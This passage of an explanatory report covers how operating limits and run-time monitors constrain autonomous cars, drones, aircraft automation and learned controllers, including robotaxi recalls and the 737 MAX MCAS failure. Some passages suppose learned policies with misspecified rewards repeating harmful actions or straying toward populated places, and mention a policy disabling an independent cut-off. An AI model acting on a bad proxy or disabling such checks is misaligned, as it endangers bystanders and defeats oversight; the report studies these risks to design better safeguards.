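The car then has to detect the edge of its ODD early enough to stop before crossing it. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, 62 metres from 40 mph and 155 metres from 65 mph. If its sensors can detect standing water from 60 metres away, it has plenty of room at 25 mph. At 40 mph it has to brake slightly harder than is comfortable, and at 65 mph it can't stop in time on a wet road. The imaginary service's lower speed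 limit in rain therefore also makes its limit on standing water enforceable.

If the trip can't continue, the car switches to its fallback and brings itself to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Cars with more serious faults have fewer safe places to stop. A car in good working order that comes to a flooded street might turn round and park in a side road. One that has lost its main lidar might pull onto the shoulder, and one that can no longer steer reliably may have to stop in its lane.

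### Why the car has to enforce its own limits

Safety engineers have often assessed a machine under defined conditions and relied on the operator to stay within them. A pilot, for example, has to avoid extreme weather. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that this is inadequate when there is no driver. By default, the car itself then has to stay within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). It may have to refuse to start a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its ODD. Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include enforcing these limits. Otherwise, a manufacturer could show that its car is safe in dry weather and deny responsibility for a crash in the rain.

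Even human supervision may not keep a system within its limits if nothing enforces them. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driver-assistance system after at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. They link the collisions to a lack of enforcement of the system's operational design domain (ODD), combined with weak monitoring of driver attention.

A car that enforces its own limits must rely on its own sensors. If it misclassifies a flooded street as a wet one, it will drive badly and also fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. Checks that use other information, such as a geofence or a flood warning from the weather service, are valuable because the same error doesn't affect them.

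### When the stopped car is the hazard

A stopped car rarely hits anyone, but it can block traffic and emergency crews. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, according to Koopman and Widen, and the fire department's count later reached 74. In many such cases, the car just stops because it can't safely handle the situation. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but they delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency.

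Moving to a better stopping place can be dangerous too. In one crash that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but staying put would have been much safer in this case.

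Many cars can also go into fallback at once. Koopman and Widen describe one mass stranding that people attributed to a concert on another street overloading the mobile network. Traffic can go round one car stopped in its lane, but if a fleet of 500 depends on the same network and that network fails, all 500 may stop together. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, which could cut communications just when ambulances most need the roads.

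The fallback has the same flaw as the irrigation controller's proxy. It reduces the car's risk of a crash but doesn't account for other people's need to use the road. Designers can partly correct this by listing places where the car must not stop, such as level crossings and fire-station exits.

Companies usually define an ODD by what the car can handle, but they could also exclude places from the service area where a stranded car would do the most harm. Of the 74 incidents, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually large number of emergency calls, yet robotaxi companies kept testing there.

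### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first.

The forum approved two texts with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. A country may adopt only parts of the regulation, or give notice that it can't adopt it at all, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

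The other text, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's approvals, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

The rules make the manufacturer describe the ODD. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, lists what the description has to include:

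- the geographic limits
- road types, road conditions and speed limits
- weather and lighting
- other road users and the traffic around the car

AUTOCRYPT reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Some features rely on a person who can take over. If that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. Other features must work without such a person. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

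Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). Under this approach, two companies in the same city could take their cars off the road at different amounts of rain. That makes sense if their sensors differ, but a regulator then has to judge whether each company has set suitable limits. Governments can restrict service areas further through permits.

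Experts were still discussing what counts as a road user a month before the vote. In May 2026 someone from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts wondered whether including animals would mean a car had to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the question in July.

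China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. It requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the person in the driving seat fails to take over (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Crash rates inside the service area

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

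| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

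The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Some of the rear-end crashes may involve human drivers who didn't expect a cautious car to brake.

The independent study by IIHS supports the main result. Its researchers counted only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human one. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other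 companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

These comparisons only cover conditions inside the ODD. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, for example, so the figures can't be used to judge how its cars would handle a blizzard. Waymo's freeway record also needs a separate comparison, because the human benchmark excludes freeway driving.

The ODD may also improve Waymo's crash figures for reasons unrelated to driving skill. Human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match them to the hours when its cars are out, and matching them to each storm would be just as difficult. If robotaxis stay off the road in a storm while people keep driving, the storm's crashes count only toward the human rate. Avoiding storms does improve safety, but that improvement comes from the ODD.

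Crash rates also exclude most of the harm from bad fallbacks. Waymo counts a crash only if it involves contact with its own vehicle, so the comparison doesn't include cases where a robotaxi just blocks an ambulance.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down but drove into the water, which swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

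The problem seems to have been how the car responded to the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo, says that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Perhaps the software wrongly rated stopping in fast traffic as more dangerous than the water, though that is a guess. Detecting the edge of an ODD only helps if the car then carries out its fallback.

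While it developed a permanent fix, Waymo restricted operations more in bad weather and updated its maps. Every affected car had this interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident, according to NHTSA (2026). A limit like this is quick to introduce because it doesn't require the car to drive any better. For example, a taxi kept in the depot during a flood warning doesn't have to judge whether water is safe to drive through. But Waymo tightened the limit for the whole fleet only after the danger had become apparent, and it was fortunate that the car in the incident was empty.

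San Antonio isn't among the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison. Even if it were, a flood that injured nobody would not have changed the injury rates.

### Construction zones on freeways

In June 2026 Waymo reported another defect, which could cause its cars to enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall potentially affects 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the car may fail to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

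Failing to recognise the zone is a competence error. Setting the wrong priority looks more like an objective error, specifically misweighting. The filing doesn't include enough detail to confirm this, since a car with sound priorities could behave the same way if it overestimated the danger from the other hazards.

Keeping the cars off freeways would prevent both failures there. It would largely solve the recognition problem if the cars recognise roadworks well on city streets. It would do much less about a bad weighting, because the cars would use the same weighting on every other road and might make a different mistake as a result.

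### Which errors an ODD contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is most useful against competence errors in conditions that the designers know to be difficult or haven't tested, provided the car can recognise those conditions early and has somewhere safe to stop. It does much less about mistakes in conditions that the designers thought they had mastered. For example, buses on city streets are within the ODD of any urban taxi, but Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and ran into it.

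Errors in a system's objective can occur anywhere in the ODD. Koopman and Widen also mention a driving system that its manufacturer programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, in violation of traffic law, until a recall. The rolling stops were part of the design, so better sensors or drier weather would not have prevented them. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, a leading safety standard for road vehicles, defines malfunctioning relative to the design intent, with the implicit assumption that a system which carries out its design perfectly will be safe.

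A smaller service area wouldn't have helped much either. If 100 robotaxis with this flaw each pass 150 stop signs a day, they will roll through 15,000 a day whether the service area covers 50 square kilometres or 500, as long as stop signs are equally common throughout and the cars drive just as far. On the farm, a smaller area meant fewer fields and so less wasted water, but a taxi fleet's exposure depends on the number of cars and how far they drive, which a geofence alone doesn't change.

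Limits on fleet size, hours and speed reduce the harm from a bad objective. Halving the fleet would halve the number of rolling stops. A ban on fast roads would not reduce that number, but it would make some other errors less severe, because a car at 25 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph.

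## How does aviation limit where an aircraft flies and how much its automation may do?

Unlike a robotaxi, which can stop in its lane if it can't continue its trip, an aircraft that stops flying falls on whatever is below it. The rules for drones therefore depend on who is underneath, including people under places the drone should never reach. Aviation also limits how far automation can move an aircraft's controls. One such limit failed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because it capped the size of each tail movement but not the number of movements.

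### Zones around a drone flight

Many drone flights in the European Union need individual permission because they are riskier than hobby flying, though not risky enough for regulators to certify the drone like an airliner. Operators can apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapts it for the EU in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), has required version 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, has required its own adaptation since 11 May.

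The aim is to keep deaths among uninvolved people on the ground below one per million flight hours, so that drones are no more dangerous to them than crewed aircraft.

An operator starts by drawing zones. The drone normally stays in the flight geography, the volume of air that contains its planned routes. A contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and if the drone strays into it, the pilot or the software must bring it back or land it safely. Together, these volumes make up the operational volume. If the drone leaves the operational volume, the operator has lost control of the flight, which EASA defines partly as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The operator must then end the flight immediately, for instance by cutting the motors. The drone should come down in the ground risk buffer, the strip of land around the operational volume.

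EASA gives sample formulas for the widths. For a small drone with several rotors, flying at 10 metres per second, the contingency margin has to cover:

- 3 metres of error in satellite positioning
- 3 metres of error in holding position
- 1 metre of error in the map
- 10 metres flown in the second before the pilot reacts
- 5 metres of braking

The total is about 22 metres. At 20 metres per second, the drone flies twice as far before the pilot reacts and takes four times the distance to brake, so the margin grows to 47 metres. A geofence that triggers the braking automatically can shorten the reaction distance. For the ground risk buffer, the simplest rule is to make it as wide as the operational volume is high.

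### An 820-metre square

Suppose an operator wants to survey a 500-metre square of farmland from a height of 100 metres. The operator chooses a contingency margin of 60 metres, which is generous for a slow drone, and a buffer of 100 metres. Both go on every side, so the outer square is 500 + 2 × (60 + 100) = 820 metres wide.

| Zones included | Width of the square | Area | Multiple of the area flown |
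|---|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | 500 m | 25.0 hectares | 1 |
| Plus contingency volume | 620 m | 38.4 hectares | 1.5 |
| Plus ground risk buffer | 820 m | 67.2 hectares | 2.7 |

The operator has to consider everyone in the outer square, and has to control all 67 hectares if the safety argument relies on keeping strangers out. The example simplifies the buffer slightly. A drone that strays upwards at 10 metres per second may reach 113 metres before it recovers, so under EASA's formula the buffer would be about 114 metres wide and the controlled area 2.9 times the area flown.

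The margins matter more on small sites. Adding the same widths around a 100-metre square produces a 420-metre square, nearly 18 times the area flown. An operator who controls only a 500-metre square of land has to work inwards from its edge, which leaves a 180-metre square, 13% of the land, for flying.

The fallback can matter even more than the size of the site. In an EASA example, a fixed-wing drone flies at 30 metres per second and needs 196 metres to turn back. If the operator only cuts the power, the drone may glide for 3 kilometres, so the zones around the same 500-metre square would cover about 189 times the area flown. If the fallback also sets the control surfaces so that the drone can't glide, the buffer shrinks to 151 metres and the zones cover less than 6 times the area flown.

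### Exchanging limits for evidence

SORA requires less proof of safety from operators who accept tighter limits. EASA puts a drone 1.5 metres across in ground risk class 5, on a scale of 1 to 10, when it flies over land with up to 500 people per square kilometre. If the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft is low, the drone needs assurance level IV out of VI, at which EASA itself has to verify the design. Over ground that the operator controls, the same drone is in class 1 and needs only level II, at which a national authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone complies.

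Restricting the hours can have a similar effect. The class falls by one if the operator can show that about 90% fewer people are at risk at the time of the flight, perhaps because the drone crosses a market square when the market is closed. In this example, the lower class would bring the drone to level III. The operator can't assume without evidence that few people are outdoors at night.

EASA also sets requirements for how reliably the drone must stay inside its zones. These containment requirements depend on the surrounding area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, or 5 kilometres if that is farther. The table gives the requirements for a drone up to 3 metres across that can't break through roofs.

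| Assurance level | Up to 5,000 people per km² | Up to 50,000 people per km² | Any density, with a crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | Low | Medium | High |
| III | Low | Low | Medium |
| IV | Low | Low | Low |

The drones with the least evidence of safety need the strongest containment. An operator who reached level II by clearing people from the ground below may therefore need stronger containment if the flight area is next to a city.

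For low containment, the drone should leave its operational volume less than once in a thousand flight hours, and the operator can simply declare that it meets this standard. Medium containment requires supporting evidence, and no single failure must be able to take the drone past the ground risk buffer. High containment adds verification by EASA and lowers the limit to once in ten thousand flight hours. A tether can meet the single-failure requirement, and so can an independent system that ends the flight when the drone crosses the boundary.

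### A drone with somewhere to go

EASA assumes that a drone out of control flies off in a random direction for a random time. Operators therefore use the average population density of the surrounding area, although they have to use the highest density inside their own zones. The assumption is reasonable for a jammed rudder or a lost radio link, but a drone flown by a learned policy with a misspecified objective might head toward a particular place. For example, a search-and-rescue drone rewarded for each person its camera finds could score more by leaving an empty moor for the nearest village. The average density of moor and village would then understate the danger.

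The rule about single failures has a similar gap. EASA defines a failure as a part no longer being able to function as intended, and it explicitly excludes errors, even though errors may cause failures. A search drone that flies to the village because of its reward has no broken part. EASA partly covers this case. At medium and high containment, it requires developers to follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly take the drone past the buffer. An independent system that cuts the power is probably better protection because, like the quarry's geofence, it works whatever the machine's goal is, as long as the policy can't disable it or corrupt its position data.

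SORA also measures harm only in deaths. EASA leaves privacy, environmental damage and slow harms such as toxic emissions to other rules. A crop-spraying drone optimizing a bad proxy could soak a field in pesticide without leaving its flight geography, and the wind could carry the spray far beyond the buffer.

### Operating conditions for a learned component

A drone or an airliner may contain a machine-learning component that works only in certain light or weather because of its training data. EASA's guidance for such components distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the operating conditions for the complete AI-based system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes those for the machine-learning component. An ODD therefore applies to a smaller part of the system than in the car industry, where it usually covers a whole driving feature.

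An aircraft's certified operating limits include its maximum speed, weight and altitude and the loads it can bear. The regulator approves these limits, the manufacturer prints them in the flight manual, and the crew must stay within them.

| Condition | Certified limit of the aircraft | ODD of the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 200 knots | Up to 140 knots, to avoid blurred images |
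| Light | Day and night | Day only, with the sun not directly ahead |
| Runway | Paved, at least 900 metres long | Clear white markings, no snow |
| Bank angle | Up to 60 degrees | Up to 20 degrees |
| Camera window | No limit | No ice or heavy rain on the glass |

At night this aircraft is within its certified limits but its runway finder is outside its own ODD, so the pilot has to find the runway without it. Conversely, the runway finder could work outside the aircraft's limits if its training photographs include steeper banks than the aircraft may fly.

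Engineers can put a known margin on many certified limits. For example, an airliner's structure has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Developers have no such factor for a neural network, which may make serious mistakes on images that differ only slightly from its training data. The network's operational design domain (ODD) is also harder to enforce than a limit such as airspeed. A pilot can read the airspeed on an instrument and compare it with the limit, but can't easily judge whether a camera image resembles the training photographs. A separate run-time monitor may have to check this and switch to a backup if the image is too different.

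EASA wants developers to show in testing that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and to control how they collect, select and label their data. It is less specific about how to derive the component's ODD from the system's domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) identifies this as a key remaining problem. For example, a rule that the aircraft lands only when visibility is above 5 kilometres has to become a rule about haze and contrast in photographs. If developers translate it badly, the component can meet its ODD and still fail in weather the aircraft is supposed to handle.

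The regulation of AI in aviation is still developing. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them. This is a kind of authority limit, because it prepares the industry for AI under human direction before AI that flies alone. EASA describes the proposal as a general set of specifications that it can later extend to more areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas.

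### Flight envelope protection

Aircraft had authority limits long before machine learning. In many modern airliners, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. This lets engineers program the computers to block commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and angles in which it can fly safely.

On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees. Pulling the stick fully back won't stall it or load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears its limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed them. This lets the pilot override the computer if it is wrong, but a panicking pilot could also exceed limits that the Airbus would enforce.

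Both designs need reliable sensors, since a computer can't prevent a stall if its airspeed reading is wrong. The A320's computers drop some of the protections when important sensors fail, which gives the pilot more freedom when the aircraft is harder to fly.

Flight envelope protection limits how an aircraft moves but does little to limit where it goes. An autopilot with the wrong altitude setting could still fly into a mountain at a normal speed with its wings level. EASA's rules for drones require this protection from assurance level III upwards and describe its purpose as protecting the flight envelope "from human errors".

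### What MCAS could do

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the controls of the Boeing 737 MAX without a command from the pilot. According to The Independent, the MAX handles differently from earlier 737s because its engines are bigger and mounted further forward. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX feel like those earlier aircraft. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

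On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official account of the first crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

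Boeing limited how far MCAS could turn the stabiliser in each activation, but raised that limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. KNKT found that the higher limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified, according to a Seattle Times story reproduced in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*.

The limit also reset after each correction by the pilot. A pilot could use the electric stabiliser switches on the control column to interrupt MCAS and undo what it had done. But about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees if the sensor still showed a high nose.

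The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), KNKT told the victims' families that the system relied too heavily on a single sensor. A warning light should have alerted the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software bug, it worked only on aircraft with an optional feature that Lion Air hadn't bought.

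### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but KNKT found that they assumed a much milder fault than the one that occurred. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) and other outlets quote the relevant passages.

| | What the assessment considered | What happened or could happen |
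|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation | 3 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Movement of the stabiliser | Up to 0.81 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| Number of activations | One | Many |
| Pilots' response | Correct, within 3 seconds | Slower on the Lion Air flight |

The nine seconds follow from the other figures, since a stabiliser that turns 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds (0.27 degrees per second) needs 9.3 seconds to turn 2.5 degrees. Boeing was relying on the pilots to stop MCAS after it had used about a third of the 2.5 degrees it was allowed.

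The assumptions also led Boeing to test less. It rated a mistaken activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore didn't test the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator or examine repeated activations. Doing so might have shown its engineers that the stabiliser could go all the way to its stop. AirInsight quotes KNKT's finding that this can happen when pilots don't correct each activation enough.

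The three-second response time came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It may be realistic for a pilot who expects a particular fault, but the Lion Air crew noticed only that the control column was getting heavier. They first pulled against it, and KNKT considered it understandable that they took longer to use the switches. Boeing had some warning of this, because one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator test and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX. Ten seconds is enough for a full activation at 0.27 degrees per second.

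The pilots had to recognise the fault before they could stop it, while dealing with several alarms at once. In September 2019 the US accident investigator, the NTSB, made seven recommendations to the FAA about assumptions of how pilots would respond in such situations. The NTSB also wanted better tools to show pilots which failure indications matter most.

### A cap on each action and a cap on the total

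Suppose 5 degrees of stabiliser movement makes an aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilots undo 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree activation. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser another half a degree out of place, so after five cycles it is off by 2.5 degrees, and the sixth activation takes it to 5. If the pilots undo only 1 degree each time, the third activation takes it to 5.5.

Keeping the original cap of 0.6 degrees would have allowed more time to respond, but it would not have limited the stabiliser's total movement. Nine uncorrected activations would still have turned it by 5.4 degrees. The fourfold increase in the cap made the fault much more dangerous, but the reset left the total with no limit except the physical stop at the end of the stabiliser's travel.

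Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, changed both the trigger and the limit:

- The software compares the two sensors. If they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the nose gets too high, and can't activate again until the angle has returned to normal.
- MCAS can't move the stabiliser to a position where the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

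The last change comes closest to capping the stabiliser's total movement. It limits the stabiliser's final position, so it accounts for earlier movements, whatever caused them. The first two changes reduce how often the software reaches that limit. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots and a working sensor-disagreement warning on every MAX.

Boeing's engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand, so it was not a learned system and had no reward to exploit. Its goal was roughly right, since lowering the nose is a sensible response when the nose is too high. The crashes began with a competence error, in which the software acted on a false reading that it had no way to check. They are therefore not evidence of how often a learned policy would push against its limits, or of how it would try to get around them.

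A learned policy's repeated actions add up in the same way, though, and a bad objective could make repetition more likely. MCAS kept acting because a broken sensor kept triggering it, but an irrigation controller with the reward from the earlier example would need no broken part to keep acting. If the farmer capped each valve opening at 20 cubic metres but not the number of openings, the controller could open the valve 50 times to improve its moisture readings and release 1,000 cubic metres. The farm's original cap worked better because it limited the water released per hour, and the regular review limited the number of hours.

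The best form of cap depends on whether later actions can undo earlier ones. An autopilot in turbulence makes thousands of small corrections in both directions, and a cap on their total would eventually stop it from making more, even if the aircraft had stayed level. A cap on the position of the control surfaces avoids this. But water that has drained into a ditch doesn't come back when the valve closes, so the farmer needs to cap the total.

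## How can a learned controller's actions be restricted while it runs?

A cap on the position of an aircraft's tail surface can stay the same throughout a flight, but a robot's safe speed changes with its distance from the nearest wall and has to be recalculated many times a second. This is usually done by a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks states or actions during operation and can block or replace actions. Engineers can remove dangerous actions from a policy's options, block actions that would lead to danger later, adjust commands slightly or hand control to a simpler controller.

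### Removing actions from the menu

A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Action masking lowers the scores of forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research platform for strategy games, sets these scores to −100,000,000, which makes the probability of a forbidden action practically zero. If a delivery robot gives equal scores to left, right, forward and reverse, each has a probability of 25%. If the mask removes forward because there is a staircase ahead, the other three rise to about 33% each.

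Developers often train the policy with the mask applied. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared this with the common alternative of penalizing each invalid action with a negative reward. Masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find their first reward.

Masking is harder to apply to a robot than to a game, because the robot's designers have to decide which actions are dangerous in which situations, whereas a game's rules already define the invalid moves. It also suits discrete choices better than continuous ones, such as a steering angle. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that researchers have used masking mainly in games and grid worlds. It would also suit a software agent with a fixed set of tools.

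### A shield that looks ahead

An action can be harmless now and still make an accident unavoidable later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore calculate in advance which actions guarantee that an accident can still be avoided. Their method, called shielding, requires a precise statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the world responds to each action.

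In their example, a controller learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible by opening and closing a valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When open, the valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and people draw off 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds.

The shield's rules cover the worst case that the model allows. If the controller opens the valve while nobody is drawing water, 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. After the controller closes the valve, the tank may lose 3 litres before the controller can reopen it, so if the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Both rules leave a margin of one litre.

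An algorithm derives these rules by combining the safety statement and the model into a game with 602 possible situations. The controller chooses actions, and the environment responds in the way that is worst for the controller. The algorithm finds the situations from which the controller can avoid failure forever, and the shield permits every action that is certain to lead to another of these situations.

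The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions at each step, which works as a computed action mask. Alternatively, it can check each action the controller chooses and replace the unsafe ones, which works even for a finished policy whose developers never planned for a shield. Neither method depends on the reward, so the tank won't overflow even if the controller has a bad objective.

### Changing a command as little as possible

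A motor accepts any command within a range, so a filter can adjust a dangerous command instead of rejecting it. One widely used method relies on a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this function with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall 12 metres away and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. From a speed of *v* it needs *v*²/(2 × 3) metres to stop. It can stop in time only if *v*²/6 is at most 12, so its highest safe speed is √72, or about 8.5 metres per second. At 3 metres from the wall, the limit falls to about 4.2 metres per second.

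A barrier function, *h*, is positive when the system has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. For the robot, it can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, where *d* is the distance to the wall:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/6

The barrier condition limits how quickly *h* may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Engineers choose the positive number *α*. While *h* is large it may fall quickly, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. A robot that starts on the safe side therefore stays there. For this robot, if *a* is its acceleration towards the wall, the condition works out as:

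*a* ≤ 3*αh*/*v* − 3

The filter calculates this limit at every step. It passes any command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the closest command that does. With several motors and obstacles, the filter must search for the command *u* that satisfies the conditions and minimises the squared difference ‖*u* − *u*<sub>nom</sub>‖², where *u*<sub>nom</sub> is the original command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation.

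The table shows the highest acceleration the filter allows when the robot is 12 metres from the wall. The robot's motor can accelerate it at up to 3 metres per second squared. Negative numbers mean the robot has to brake.

| Speed (m/s) | Room left after an emergency stop (m) | Limit with *α* = 1 | Limit with *α* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 | None | None |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 3.8 | −1.4 | None |
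| 8 | 1.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 8.5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

With *α* = 1, the filter changes a commanded acceleration of 2 to 0 when the robot is moving at 6 metres per second. A higher *α* makes the filter wait longer and then brake more abruptly. The most permissive filter acts only when a command would take the robot past its highest safe speed, which is 8.5 metres per second at this distance. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a cautious filter keeps overriding a competent policy, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy reach the safety limit, where sudden interventions are disruptive.

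Sometimes no command satisfies every safety condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where these conditions conflict with what the machine can physically do. A robot already moving at 9 metres per second, for example, would have to brake harder than its brakes allow. Filters can also prevent a machine from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that settle in the wrong place or loop endlessly. A robot whose goal is directly behind a pillar might stop in front of the pillar.

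### Handing control to a simpler machine

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, keeps a simple controller in reserve. Engineers verify that this backup can keep the system safe if it takes over within a certain range of states. A monitor lets the learned controller run while the system is in that range. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a switching rule in which the monitor predicts the state that the next command would produce, passes the command if that state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup's command.

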